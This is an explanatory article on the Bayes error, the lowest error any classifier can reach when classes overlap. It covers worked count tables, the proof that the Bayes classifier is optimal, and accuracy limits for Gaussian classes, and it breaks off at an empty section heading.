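# The Bayes error: the limit on classification accuracy when classes overlap

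## What are overlapping classes, and what is the Bayes error?

Classification is the task of assigning a case to one of a fixed set of classes on the basis of measurements. For example, a classifier might assign a patient to "sick" or "healthy" from a blood test, or a printed mark to one of the ten digits from a scan. Classes often overlap, meaning that the same measurements occur in more than one class. Some sick people and some healthy people have the same blood value, so a rule that uses only that value cannot tell them apart and will be wrong about some of them. Because of the overlap, even the best possible rule makes some errors, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. One minus the Bayes error is the accuracy limit, the highest expected accuracy that any classifier can have using those measurements.

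The Bayes error matters to anyone whose classifier stops improving at, say, 90% accuracy, because the method may be poor or the remaining errors may be unavoidable. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*, point out that a plateau below 100% need not reflect a weakness of the algorithm. An engineer who does not know the limit may keep looking for a classifier more accurate than the problem allows, a search that Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, describe as impossible.

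### A table of 1,000 cases

Suppose that 1,000 cases belong to two classes, A and B, and that an instrument gives each case a low, middle or high reading.

| | Low | Middle | High | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 400 | 120 | 30 | 550 |
| Class B | 50 | 180 | 220 | 450 |
| Both classes | 450 | 300 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Share in class A | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The reading is the only feature here, but in general a case has several features, which together make up the instance, x. The label, y, is the class treated as correct for that case. A classifier is any rule that assigns a class to every possible x. Its error rate is the share of cases in which the assigned class differs from the label, and its accuracy is the share in which they match.

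The right-hand column gives the priors, which are the shares of all cases that belong to each class (0.55 for A and 0.45 for B). Without a reading, the best strategy is to guess A every time, which is right in 55% of cases.

Knowing the reading improves on that, and there are two ways to turn the counts into proportions. Dividing each count by its row total gives the class-conditional distribution, which describes how the readings spread within one class. Of the 450 members of B, 40% have a middle reading. Dividing each count by its column total gives the posterior, the probability of a class once the reading is known. Of the 300 cases with a middle reading, 60% belong to B. Bayes' formula connects the two. Multiplying the prior of B by the share of B with a middle reading gives 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, and dividing that by the share of all cases with a middle reading, 0.30, gives the posterior,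 0.60.

The best rule picks the class with the larger count in each column. It assigns low readings to A, which misclassifies 50 members of B, and assigns middle and high readings to B, which misclassifies 120 and 30 members of A. The total is 200 errors in 1,000 cases, so the Bayes error is 20% and the accuracy limit is 80%. With three readings and two classes, there are only eight possible rules, so the other seven are easy to check. Assigning middle readings to A, for instance, raises the total to 260. The middle column has 30% of the cases but 60% of the unavoidable errors, because the posterior there is closest to one half.

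The counts in this example represent true long-run frequencies, and the 80% is an expected accuracy. On 100 new cases, the best rule will get 80 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so a score of 85 on one small test would not contradict the limit. A list of the original 1,000 cases by name and class would score perfectly on those cases, but that would not contradict the limit either, because the list uses the name instead of the reading. It also does not help classify new cases.

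### From counts to densities

Most measurements vary continuously. *Bayesian decision theory*, a textbook chapter by Richard Duda, Peter Hart and David Stork, uses the example of a conveyor belt that carries sea bass and salmon past an observer who measures how light each fish is. Fish of one species differ among themselves, so each species has its own curve of how common each lightness is. Such a curve is a class-conditional density, p(x|i). The area under it between two values of x is the share of class i whose measurement lies between them, and the whole area is 1. The density replaces the proportions along one row of the table. With π_i for the prior of class i, Bayes' formula gives the posterior at every x:

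posterior of class i at x = π_i p(x|i) / Σ_k π_k p(x|k)

The denominator adds up the same product for all classes, so the posteriors at any x sum to 1. In a hypothetical example from the chapter, two classes have priors of two thirds and one third, and their posteriors at a measurement of 14 are about 0.92 and 0.08.

The Bayes classifier is the rule that picks, at every x, the class with the highest true posterior. At a measurement of 14 it picks the first class, and it is wrong about the 8% of such cases that belong to the second. Its error rate over all cases is the Bayes error, R*. For two classes,

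R* = ∫ min[π_1 p(x|1), π_2 p(x|2)] dx

The Bayes error, R*, is the area under both curves after each is scaled by its prior. In the table, the integral becomes the sum of the smaller count in each column, 50 + 120 + 30. If η(x) is the posterior of class 1, then R* is the average of min[η(x), 1 − η(x)] over all cases. With more than two classes, R* is one minus the average of the highest posterior.

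Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), define the Bayes error as the lowest probability of error among all functions from measurements to classes. The Bayes classifier attains this minimum, and the proof is short. It is an ideal rule because it requires the true distributions, which nobody has in practice. A Bayesian model differs from the Bayes classifier in that it estimates the densities from data before applying Bayes' formula, and the estimates may be wrong.

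If no value of x can occur in both classes, R* is zero. If the two densities are identical, x doesn't help tell the classes apart, and R* equals the smaller prior. Real problems usually fall between these extremes. Metzner and colleagues observe that classes overlap slightly almost everywhere, because almost any x has some tiny probability density under every class, but that two classes are confused most in the region where both are common.

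The Bayes error weights all mistakes equally. If missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm, the best rule minimises the expected loss instead of the error rate. The lowest achievable expected loss is called the Bayes risk, and it equals the Bayes error when every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer has a loss of 0.

### Where overlap comes from

The most common cause of overlap is probably that the features leave out something that matters. Devroye and colleagues give the example of a doctor who measures only the water content of a patient's body. The measurement can show that the patient is dehydrated, but not whether the cause is drinking too little in hot weather, severe diarrhoea or something else. Two patients with the same x can then have different labels. Measuring water content more precisely would not separate them, but asking what they had drunk might.

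Measurement noise can create overlap between classes that would otherwise be perfectly distinct. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed a machine that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents in "An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions" (December 1957, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). The machine magnetised each character, passed it under a read head, and sampled the resulting voltage at a series of points. With perfect printing and noiseless electronics, every "4" would give one fixed set of voltages and every "9" another, and the machine would never err. Worn printing and electrical noise scatter the voltages around those values. When the scatter is wide enough, a set of voltages produced by a "4" could equally well have come from a "9".

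Errors may also come from the labels. Some labels are wrong, so a prediction that matches the true class is counted as an error. Others are disputed because there is no correct answer. Metzner and colleagues cite ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that many people labelled through Amazon's crowdworking service Mechanical Turk. Different people may put the same ambiguous picture into different categories. They argue that the problem is worst in biology and medicine, where categories are often loosely defined and individual samples vary widely.

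Errors in labels and noise in measurements can leave different patterns in the data. Wheat and colleagues distinguish "noisy labels", where wrongly labelled points are scattered through the interior of each class, from "noisy edges", where the classes mix along their border. The Bayes error can be the same in both cases, but they suspect that methods for estimating it may behave differently. They focused their own tests on noisy edges because these resemble the machinery sensor data they were interested in.

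Finally, the outcome itself may involve chance. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, no measurement made beforehand could show whether a particular radioactive atom will decay in the next hour. If the atom's half-life is one hour, the posterior probability of "decays" is one half, and so is the Bayes error. Such clear cases are rare. Chance and a missing feature look the same in the data, since both leave a posterior strictly between 0 and 1, and an outcome that seems random today may turn out to depend on something nobody thought to record.

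### A limit for particular features and labels

So a Bayes error above zero does not show that the world is random. Devroye and colleagues illustrate this with an invented course in which three quantities fully determine whether a student passes: T, the hours of television watched, B, the number of beers a day, and E, a catch-all for laziness and learning difficulties. The student passes if T + B + E is less than 7 and fails otherwise. The three quantities are independent, and each follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small values are common and large ones are rare.

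An observer who knows T, B and E can predict every result correctly. But E is intangible, and an observer who knows only T and B can only estimate the probability of a pass. That probability is 1 − e^−(7−T−B) when T + B is below 7, and it falls to one half when T + B is about 6.31. The Bayes classifier therefore predicts a pass below that value and a failure above it, and it is wrong for about 2.0% of students. If the observer knows only T, the Bayes error is about 2.7%. (The book prints 2.2%, but its own formula gives 2.7%.) With no information, the best rule is to predict a pass for everybody, which is wrong for 3.0% of students. The error rises across these cases only because the observer has measured less about the same students.

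These errors are small because few students fail. The book adds, as an exercise, that a different distribution for E can bring the Bayes error from T and B as close to 50% as one likes. Someone who sees only T and B can then do hardly better than toss a coin, even though T, B and E together still fully determine the outcome.

The Bayes error depends on how the labels are assigned as well as on the features. Suppose seven out of ten annotators would call a photograph a wolf and the other three would call it a dog. If the label comes from one annotator picked at random, the best prediction is "wolf", and it is wrong 30% of the time. If the label is the majority vote of all ten, the same prediction is always right.

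The Bayes error also depends on the mix of cases. In another example from Devroye and colleagues, a student who studies x hours a week passes with probability x/(c + x), where c is a fixed number of hours. The Bayes classifier predicts a pass for anyone who studies more than c hours. At a school that makes everyone study exactly c hours, each student has an even chance of passing and the Bayes error is 50%. At a school where study times are spread evenly from 0 to 4c, it is about 31%, because many students study much more or much less than c hours and their results are easier to predict. The link between study and success is the same at both schools. A figure for "the" Bayes error of a task such as diagnosis or image recognition is therefore incomplete without the features, the source of the labels and the population of cases.

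### History

In September 1949 Hoel and Peterson, in *A Solution to the Problem of Optimum Classification*, showed how to divide the space of measurements into regions, one for each population, to maximise the probability of a correct classification. Their theorem covers any number of populations but requires the populations' distributions to be known. Abraham Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) set out a general theory of decisions that minimise expected loss. Chow drew on it in his 1957 paper on reading machines, where he called the best rule the "Bayes strategy" and its expected loss the "Bayes risk". Cover and Hart, in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (January 1967), used the term "Bayes probability of error" for the minimum over all decision rules. They proved that giving each new case the class of the most similar known case leads to at most twice this error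 rate when the sample is very large. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (January 1970) deals with systems that may decline to classify a doubtful case. In the table of 1,000 cases, a rule that declined all 300 middle readings would make 80 errors on the remaining 700, an error rate of about 11% instead of 20%.

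## Why can no classifier beat the Bayes classifier?

The Bayes classifier picks the most probable class at each x, so no other classifier has a lower chance of error at any x. No other classifier can therefore have a lower error on average. This proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, the number of features or how the competing classifier was made, so it applies equally to a neural network, a human expert and a rule written by hand.

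### The proof

Consider all the cases that share one value of x. A classifier h uses only x, so it gives all of them the same class, j. The share of these cases that belong to class j is the posterior, P(j|x). The classifier is right about that share and wrong about the rest:

probability that h is wrong at x = 1 − P(j|x)

This probability is smallest when j is the class with the highest posterior, which is the Bayes classifier's choice. If several classes tie for the highest posterior, choosing any of them gives the same probability of error. In the table of 1,000 cases, 40% of the middle readings belong to A and 60% to B. Assigning them all to A therefore misclassifies 60% of them, and assigning them all to B misclassifies 40%, the lowest error rate any rule can achieve on those readings.

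The argument relies on the guess and the label being independent once x is fixed, which Columbia University's *Proof that the Bayes Decision Rule is Optimal* covers in a separate step. They are independent because h(x) is then a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. Across the whole population, a good classifier's guesses match the labels most of the time only because both depend on x.

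The second step averages over x. Since h is at least as likely to be wrong as the Bayes classifier at every x, its overall error rate R(h) satisfies

R(h) = E[1 − P(h(x)|x)] ≥ E[1 − max_j P(j|x)] = R*

where E stands for the average over all cases. With two classes the posteriors are η(x) and 1 − η(x), and the best guess is wrong with the smaller of these probabilities, so R* = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]. For the table this gives 0.45 × 0.111 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.20.

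The inequality also applies to trained classifiers, because training on any sample produces a function of x, and the inequality holds for every such function on new cases.

### The area under both curves

Davenport and Romberg (2017), in *The Bayes Classifier*, prove the same theorem by dividing up the space of measurements. A classifier splits this space into regions, one for each class, and within the region for class k it is right only about members of k. Its accuracy is therefore

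1 − R(h) = Σ_k ∫ over region k of π_k p(x|k) dx

A classifier that picks class k at x adds the height of the scaled curve π_k p(x|k) to its accuracy. The Bayes classifier always picks the class with the tallest curve. With two classes, this leaves out the height of the lower curve at each x, so R* is the area where the regions under the two curves overlap, ∫ min[π_1 p(x|1), π_2 p(x|2)] dx. This formula agrees with the one that uses η(x) because π_1 p(x|1) equals η(x) times the density of all cases at x.

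Textbooks usually draw this as two humps that cross at one point, with their overlap shaded. The best boundary is at the crossing. The shaded area to its left represents misclassified members of the right-hand class, and the shaded area to its right represents misclassified members of the left-hand class. Moving the boundary in either direction keeps all of this error and adds a roughly triangular piece between the two curves.

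The overlap can also be calculated from the distance between the curves. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, starts from the fact that the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference:

min(a, b) = ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|

Let a and b be the heights of the two scaled curves at x. The areas under the curves are the priors, which sum to 1, so integrating gives

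R* = ½(1 − ∫ |π_1 p(x|1) − π_2 p(x|2)| dx)

In the table, A and B differ by 350 cases in the low column, 60 in the middle and 190 in the high one. These differences add up to 600 of the 1,000 cases, or 0.60, so the Bayes error is ½(1 − 0.60) = 0.20, as before.

If the classes are equally common, the formula becomes R* = ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, ½ ∫ |p(x|1) − p(x|2)| dx, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It equals the largest possible difference between the two classes' probabilities for the same set of measurements. In the table, the difference is largest for the low reading, which 72.7% of A and 11.1% of B have, so TV is 0.616. If A and B were equally common, the Bayes error would be ½(1 − 0.616), or 19.2%. Some authors, including Devroye and colleagues, leave the ½ out of the definition, so their distance runs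 from 0 to 2.

The best classifier depends on the priors as well as the densities. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) includes the priors in its formula for the overlap but describes the best classifier as the one that picks the class with the higher density at x, which is correct only when the classes are equally common. Suppose A makes up 95% of cases and the readings within each class are distributed as before. Picking the higher density still assigns middle and high readings to B and is now wrong for 26.5% of all cases. The Bayes classifier assigns every reading to A and is wrong for 5%.

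Since R* falls only as the distance grows, anything that limits the distance also sets a minimum error. *Thermodynamics of Classifiers* (Hasegawa, 2026) applies this to physical systems such as a receptor in a cell that distinguishes harmful molecules from harmless ones. The system starts in the same state for both classes, which are equally common, and then jumps at random between states at rates that depend on the class. An observer guesses the class from the state after a time τ. If r is the sum of the two classes' initial jump rates, the error is at least ½(1 − √(1 − e^(−rτ))). This minimum is 50% when rτ is 0, because the system has not yet jumped, and by the time rτ is 1, no rule for guessing the class from the final state can have an error rate below 10.2%.

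### The cost of departing from the Bayes classifier

The proof also shows how much worse any other classifier is. At an x where h agrees with the Bayes classifier, the two have the same chance of error. Where they disagree and there are only two classes, h picks the less likely class, so it is wrong with the larger of the probabilities η(x) and 1 − η(x) instead of the smaller. The difference between them is |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over all cases gives the excess error:

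R(h) − R* = E[|2η(x) − 1| · 1{h differs from the Bayes classifier at x}]

The last factor is 1 where the two rules differ and 0 elsewhere. In the table, middle readings make up 30% of cases, and |2 × 0.40 − 1| = 0.20, so assigning them to A raises the error rate by 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 percentage points, from 20% to 26%. Changing the low readings to B would add 35 points, and changing the high readings to A would add 19. Each of the eight possible rules has an error rate of 20% plus the increases from whichever of these three changes it makes.

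A rule that reverses all three choices is wrong 80% of the time, which is the worst possible result. 37steps, a website about pattern recognition, shows that the error rate in any two-class problem lies between R* and 1 − R*. A two-class classifier that is wrong 90% of the time is still useful, because swapping its answers gives an error rate of 10%.

Disagreeing with the Bayes classifier lowers accuracy only slightly where the posteriors are close to one half. If η(x) is 0.51 for half of all cases, a classifier that chooses the other class for those cases and matches the Bayes classifier on the rest is less accurate by only 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 percentage point. So two classifiers can have almost the same accuracy and still disagree on half of all cases.

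For the same reason, a small error in the boundary raises the error rate only slightly. *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification Information Geometry and Excess Risk* (2026) analyses classifiers whose parameters are slightly off. With smooth densities, such a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier only in a thin strip along the true boundary. The width of the strip and the added chance of error for each case inside it are both roughly proportional to the parameter error, so the excess error is roughly proportional to the square of the parameter error. Halving the error in the boundary's position cuts the excess error to about a quarter.

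### Why random guessing does not help

A classifier may also choose at random, for example by tossing a coin when the posteriors are close. If it picks class j with probability q_j at some x, its chance of being right there is Σ_j q_j P(j|x). This is a weighted average of the posteriors, so it cannot exceed the highest one. The coin toss must be independent of the label given x, since otherwise it would be an additional feature. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) includes the same result for random mixtures of whole classifiers, whose lowest achievable error equals that of single classifiers.

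A classifier could instead choose classes in proportion to their posteriors, answering A for 40% of middle readings and B for 60%. With two classes, this is wrong with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). For the table, the average error is 0.089 + 0.144 + 0.053, or 28.6%, compared with 20% for always picking the likelier class. Psychologists call this strategy probability matching, and people often use it when predicting a series of chance events. Three experiments in *Banking on a Bad Bet* linked it to people's expectations about the coming series as a whole. Someone who expects six Bs and four As in the next ten cases may try to produce the same mix of guesses, although guessing B every time would be right more often.

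Matching has at most twice the Bayes error, because 2η(1 − η) is at most twice the smaller of η and 1 − η. The factor of two in Cover and Hart's result on nearest neighbours comes from this bound. Davenport and Romberg explain that in a very large sample, the most similar known case is so close to x that its label is in effect a random draw from the posterior at x.

Randomising can improve accuracy when some other requirement rules out the Bayes classifier. For example, demographic parity, a fairness requirement, requires a classifier to give the positive class to the same share of each group. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example where the only non-random classifiers that meet this requirement assign everyone to the same class and are wrong half the time. A randomised classifier meets it with an error rate of 3/8. This doesn't contradict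 the theorem, because the Bayes classifier, which doesn't have to meet the fairness requirement, is at least as accurate as any of these classifiers.

### More than two classes

Neither step of the proof depends on the number of classes. With K classes,

R* = 1 − ∫ max_k π_k p(x|k) dx

The integral is the area under the upper outline of all the scaled curves. *BOLT* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the formula that adds one class at a time. A rule that always answers "class 1" has accuracy π_1. Allowing "class 2" as an answer raises the accuracy by the area that is above the first curve and below the second. Allowing "class 3" adds the area that is above both of those curves and below the third, and so on. In the table, always answering A is right 55% of the time, and allowing B adds 6 points from the middle readings and 19 from the high ones, for a total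 of 80%.

With more than two classes, the best guess can be wrong more often than it is right. If three classes have posteriors of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the Bayes classifier picks the first and is wrong 60% of the time. Choosing the second class instead costs 0.05, and choosing the third costs 0.15. In general the excess error is the average gap between the highest posterior and the posterior of the chosen class, a formula that *Enhancing Learning with Label Differential Privacy by Vector Approximation* (2024) proves for any number of classes:

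R(h) − R* = E[max_k P(k|x) − P(h(x)|x)]

With two classes, the gap is |2η(x) − 1|, as above, and a classifier's error is at most 1 − R*. This upper limit does not apply in general to three or more classes, where a sufficiently bad classifier can be wrong every time even if the Bayes error is well above zero.

Always guessing the most common class has an error rate of one minus the largest prior, so the Bayes error R* cannot be higher than that. The largest of K priors is at least 1/K, so R* is also at most 1 − 1/K, the looser limit given in *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (2011). For ten equally common classes, both limits are 90%.

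R* can equal one minus the largest prior even when the features are informative. In the version of the table where A makes up 95% of cases, a high reading raises the probability of B from 5% to 32%. A is still the best guess, so the instrument does not improve accuracy, even though its readings are useful for estimating the probabilities.

Error rates are also harder to compare when the number of classes differs. 37steps gives the example of a classifier that is wrong half the time on 50 equally common classes, with its errors spread evenly over all pairs of classes. It confuses any given pair only about 1% of the time, which would be an excellent result in a two-class problem.

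### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to classifiers that use the same features. Quantities that a classifier calculates from x are not new features, because calculating them and then choosing a class is another function of x. An accidental clue can be a new feature, however. If all the photographs of wolves came from one camera and the file format identifies that camera, a classifier that uses the format has an extra feature.

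It also assumes that every mistake costs the same. Suppose that class B in the table is "sick", and that missing a sick patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The Bayes classifier misses 50 sick patients and raises 150 false alarms, for a total cost of 650. Calling everyone sick raises 550 false alarms and misses nobody, so it costs 550, although its error rate is 55%. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives a formula for the lowest expected cost when missing class 1 costs 1 − α and a false alarm costs α:

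E[min((1 − α)η(x), α(1 − η(x)))]

When α is ½, every mistake costs ½ and the result is half the Bayes error.

Other measures of performance have their own best values. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) argues that the plain error rate is a poor summary when one class is rare, since a classifier can get a low error rate by ignoring that class. One alternative is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates within each class. When A makes up 95% of cases, always answering A has an error rate of 5% but a balanced error rate of 50%. Assigning middle and high readings to B raises the error rate to 26.5% but lowers the balanced error rate to 19.2%, which is also the Bayes error for equally common classes, because balancing gives both classes equal weight.

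Every case must get an answer, too, since declining the doubtful ones can bring the error rate on the rest below R*.

Finally, the test cases must come from the distribution that defines R*. In *Pattern Classification*, Duda, Hart and Stork (2001) plot how the error rate changes linearly with the class prior when the decision boundary stays fixed. The best rule for the table is wrong about 27.3% of A and 11.1% of B, so its error rate is 20% when A makes up 55% of cases but 15.2% when A makes up 25%. Its accuracy of 84.8% on the second population is above the original limit of 80%, but it is exactly the limit for that population.

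## How is the limit calculated in one and two dimensions?

Anyone who knows the priors and the class-conditional densities can calculate the Bayes error in two steps. The first is to find the crossing points, where the class with the highest prior-weighted density changes. The second is to add up the share of each class that falls on the wrong side of those points, weighted by its prior. With one feature, as Nielsen notes, this takes only the crossing points and each class's cumulative distribution, which gives the share of the class below any value. With two features, the crossing points become lines or curves, and the shares on the wrong side have simple formulas only in special cases.

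### Two uniform densities

Suppose that class 1 covers the range from 0 to 1 evenly, class 2 covers the range from 0.6 to 1.6 evenly, and the two are equally common. Both densities have a height of 1, so both scaled curves have a height of 0.5. They overlap between 0.6 and 1.0, and the area under both is

R* = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

The accuracy limit is therefore 80%. Outside the overlap, the class is certain, and inside it any guess is right half the time. A cut anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0 gives the same 20% error, so many classifiers are equally good.

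If class 1 makes up 70% of cases instead, its scaled curve is higher throughout the overlap. The Bayes classifier then assigns the whole overlap to class 1, and the error falls to 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. A cut at 0.8, in the middle of the overlap, still gives an error of 20%.

### Two Gaussian densities

Most worked examples use the Gaussian or "normal" density, the bell-shaped curve. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, give two reasons for its popularity. Central-limit theorems make it common in nature, and it is the simplest distribution that allows any correlation between features. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the density is

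p(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The variance is σ². The function Φ(z) gives the share of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.841.

Let class 1 have mean 0 and class 2 have mean d, both with a standard deviation of 1, and let them be equally common. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

ln[p(x|1) / p(x|2)] = −x²/2 + (x − d)²/2 = d²/2 − dx

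This is positive when x is below d/2, so the Bayes classifier cuts halfway between the means. A member of class 1 is on the wrong side if its value is above d/2, which has probability 1 − Φ(d/2). The probability for class 2 is the same by symmetry. Hence

accuracy limit = Φ(d/2)

| Separation d | Accuracy limit | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
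| 3 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

When the common standard deviation is not 1, d is the distance between the means divided by that standard deviation. If two kinds of bolt have mean lengths of 40 and 50 mm and both have a standard deviation of 5 mm, then d is 2, the best cut is at 45 mm, and the limit is 84.1%. Measuring in inches would not change d or the limit.

Each further unit of separation raises the limit by less, from 15.0 percentage points between 1 and 2 to 4.4 between 3 and 4. A limit of 90% requires a separation of 2.56, and a limit of 99% requires 4.65. The limit never reaches 100%, because the tails of a Gaussian never end.

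### Unequal priors

When one class is more common, the scaled curves cross closer to the mean of the rarer class. Setting π_1 p(x|1) equal to π_2 p(x|2) and taking logarithms gives

cut = d/2 + ln(π_1/π_2) / d

With d = 2 and priors of 0.7 and 0.3, the cut moves from 1 to 1 + 0.847/2, or about 1.42. Class 1 is then wrong with probability 1 − Φ(1.42), or 7.7%, and class 2 with probability Φ(1.42 − 2), or 28.2%. The Bayes error is

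R* = 0.7 × 0.077 + 0.3 × 0.282 = 0.139

So the limit is about 86.1%. A cut at the midpoint misclassifies 15.9% of each class, for an accuracy of 84.1%. Moving the cut from the midpoint to the best position raises overall accuracy by 2 percentage points but nearly doubles the error rate within the rarer class. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) gives general formulas for the two classes' error rates. The formulas include an extra factor for the number of training cases per feature, and this factor must be set to 1 to get the true limit.

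The second term of the cut has d in its denominator, so the prior matters most when the classes are close together. With d = 0.5 and priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the cut is at 4.64, far beyond both means. Almost every case goes to class 1, so the limit exceeds the 90% accuracy of always guessing class 1 by less than one case in a million.

### Unequal spreads

Two classes can have the same mean and still be partly distinguishable. Suppose both means are 0, the standard deviations are 1 and 2, and the classes are equally common. The narrow class has the higher density near 0 and the wide class has the higher density far from 0. The densities are equal where

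exp(−x²/2) = ½ exp(−x²/8)

which gives x² = (8/3) ln 2, so there are two cuts, at about −1.36 and 1.36. Between them lie 82.6% of the narrow class, and outside them lie 49.7% of the wide class. The limit is the average of these, about 66.1%. A classifier with only one cut can reach 58.1% at most.

The formula Φ(d/2) does not apply here because the classes have different standard deviations. Researchers sometimes divide the distance between the means by a single value anyway, such as the average or the root mean square of the two standard deviations. With equal means, either choice gives d = 0 and a limit of 50%, which is too low. If the means are 0 and 2, the two cuts are at about −2.57 and 1.24 and the true limit is 77.3%. Using the average gives 74.8%, and using the root mean square gives 73.6%.

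Das and Geisler work backwards from the exact limit, defining the separation of any two classes as the d that would give the same limit for two equally common Gaussians with equal spread. For standard deviations of 1 and 2 and equal means, this d is 0.83. They also show that in one dimension the average standard deviation gives the right answer when the means are very far apart, where the outer cut hardly matters. Even when the means are 0 and 2, that cut adds only 0.3 points.

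Nielsen states that two scaled Gaussians with different standard deviations cross at exactly two points. This is true for equal priors but not always for unequal ones. In the example with equal means, the narrow class has twice the density of the wide one at 0, and this ratio is smaller everywhere else. If the narrow class makes up less than a third of all cases, its scaled curve is lower everywhere, so the curves never cross and the Bayes classifier assigns every case to the wide class.

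### Three classes on a line

Three equally common Gaussians with means at 0, 2 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 need cuts at 1 and 3. The two outer classes can go wrong on one side only, so each is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%. The middle class can go wrong on both sides and is right with probability 2Φ(1) − 1, or 68.3%. The limit is the average:

(0.841 + 0.683 + 0.841) / 3 = 0.788

Adding classes at the same spacing lowers the limit further, because a larger share of them have two neighbours. For K classes spaced d apart, the limit is 1 − 2(K − 1)(1 − Φ(d/2))/K. With ten classes spaced 2 apart, the limit is 71.4%. As K grows, it approaches 68.3%, the accuracy for a class with two neighbours.

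### Two correlated features

With two features, each Gaussian class forms a cloud of points in the plane. The correlation ρ between the features runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if members of a class that are high on one feature tend to be high on the other, and negative if they tend to be low on the other.

Suppose that the means of two equally common classes differ by 1 on each feature, that each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and that ρ is the same in both classes. Either feature alone has d = 1 and a limit of 69.1%. To find the limit for the pair, replace the two features by their sum and their difference. This loses nothing, because the original features can be recovered from them. The difference has the same distribution in both classes and is independent of the sum, so it does not help. The sum has means that are 2 apart and a variance of 2 + 2ρ. Therefore

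d = 2 / √(2 + 2ρ), or d² = 2 / (1 + ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Separation d | Accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 4.47 | 98.7% |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 71.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 69.6% |

With a negative correlation, a case that is unusually high on one feature tends to be low on the other, so the deviations partly cancel in the sum, whereas a positive correlation makes them add up. At a correlation of 0.9, the second feature mostly repeats the first, so the pair is hardly better than one feature.

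### The Mahalanobis distance

The same reduction to one number works for any number of Gaussian features, provided the classes have the same covariance matrix, Σ. This matrix lists the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair, which is their correlation times their standard deviations. Let δ be the vector of differences between the two means. In the logarithm of the ratio of the densities, the squared terms cancel as they did in one dimension. Apart from a constant, what remains is a weighted sum of the features:

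T = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

The Bayes classifier needs only T, and its boundary is a straight line, or a plane with three features. T is itself Gaussian. Its means in the two classes differ by δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, and its variance within each class is also δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Dividing the difference between the means by the standard deviation gives

d = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

This distance, d, is the Mahalanobis distance, and the one-dimensional results apply to it unchanged. The accuracy limit is Φ(d/2) when the classes are equally common. When one class is more common, the cut shifts as it does in one dimension.

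For two features, Das and Geisler write the distance in terms of the separations d_1 and d_2 that each feature has alone:

d² = (d_1² + d_2² − 2ρ d_1 d_2) / (1 − ρ²)

The effect of correlation depends on the signs of d_1 and d_2. If class 2 is higher on the first feature and lower on the second, a positive correlation raises the limit and a negative one lowers it. With a correlation of 0.5, separations of 1 and −1 give a limit of 84.1%, compared with 71.8% when both separations are 1.

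A feature that is useless alone can also help. Suppose the first feature has a separation of 1 and the second has the same distribution in both classes, so that d_2 is 0. If their correlation is 0.8, d is 1.67 and the limit rises from 69.1% to 79.8%. The second feature helps because it shows much of the first feature's random variation, which the classifier can subtract.

### Where the formula stops

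The formula Φ(d/2) applies to two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that no closed formula exists in general for more classes or for unequal covariances.

Some special cases are still easy. The calculation for three classes on a line required only Φ, because all the boundaries were parallel. Another easy case has two round clouds with the same centre, equal priors, and standard deviations of 1 and 2 on each feature. The boundary is a circle of radius 1.92, which contains 84.3% of the narrow class, while 63.0% of the wide class lies outside it. The limit is 73.6%, compared with 66.1% with only one of the features.

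These formulas no longer apply after small changes to the classes. If three round clouds with standard deviations of 1 have their centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2, the best classifier assigns each class a wedge of the plane, and finding the probability inside a wedge requires numerical integration. The limit is 74.5%, compared with 78.8% for three classes on a line, where the outer two are 4 apart. When two classes have different covariance matrices, the boundary is usually an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, and the integral must again be computed numerically.

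In all these cases the Bayes classifier is still easy to write down, because it only compares densities at one point. *Bayes Classifiers*, a set of course notes from George Mason University, also distinguishes finding the best rule from finding its error rate.

### Adding up a grid

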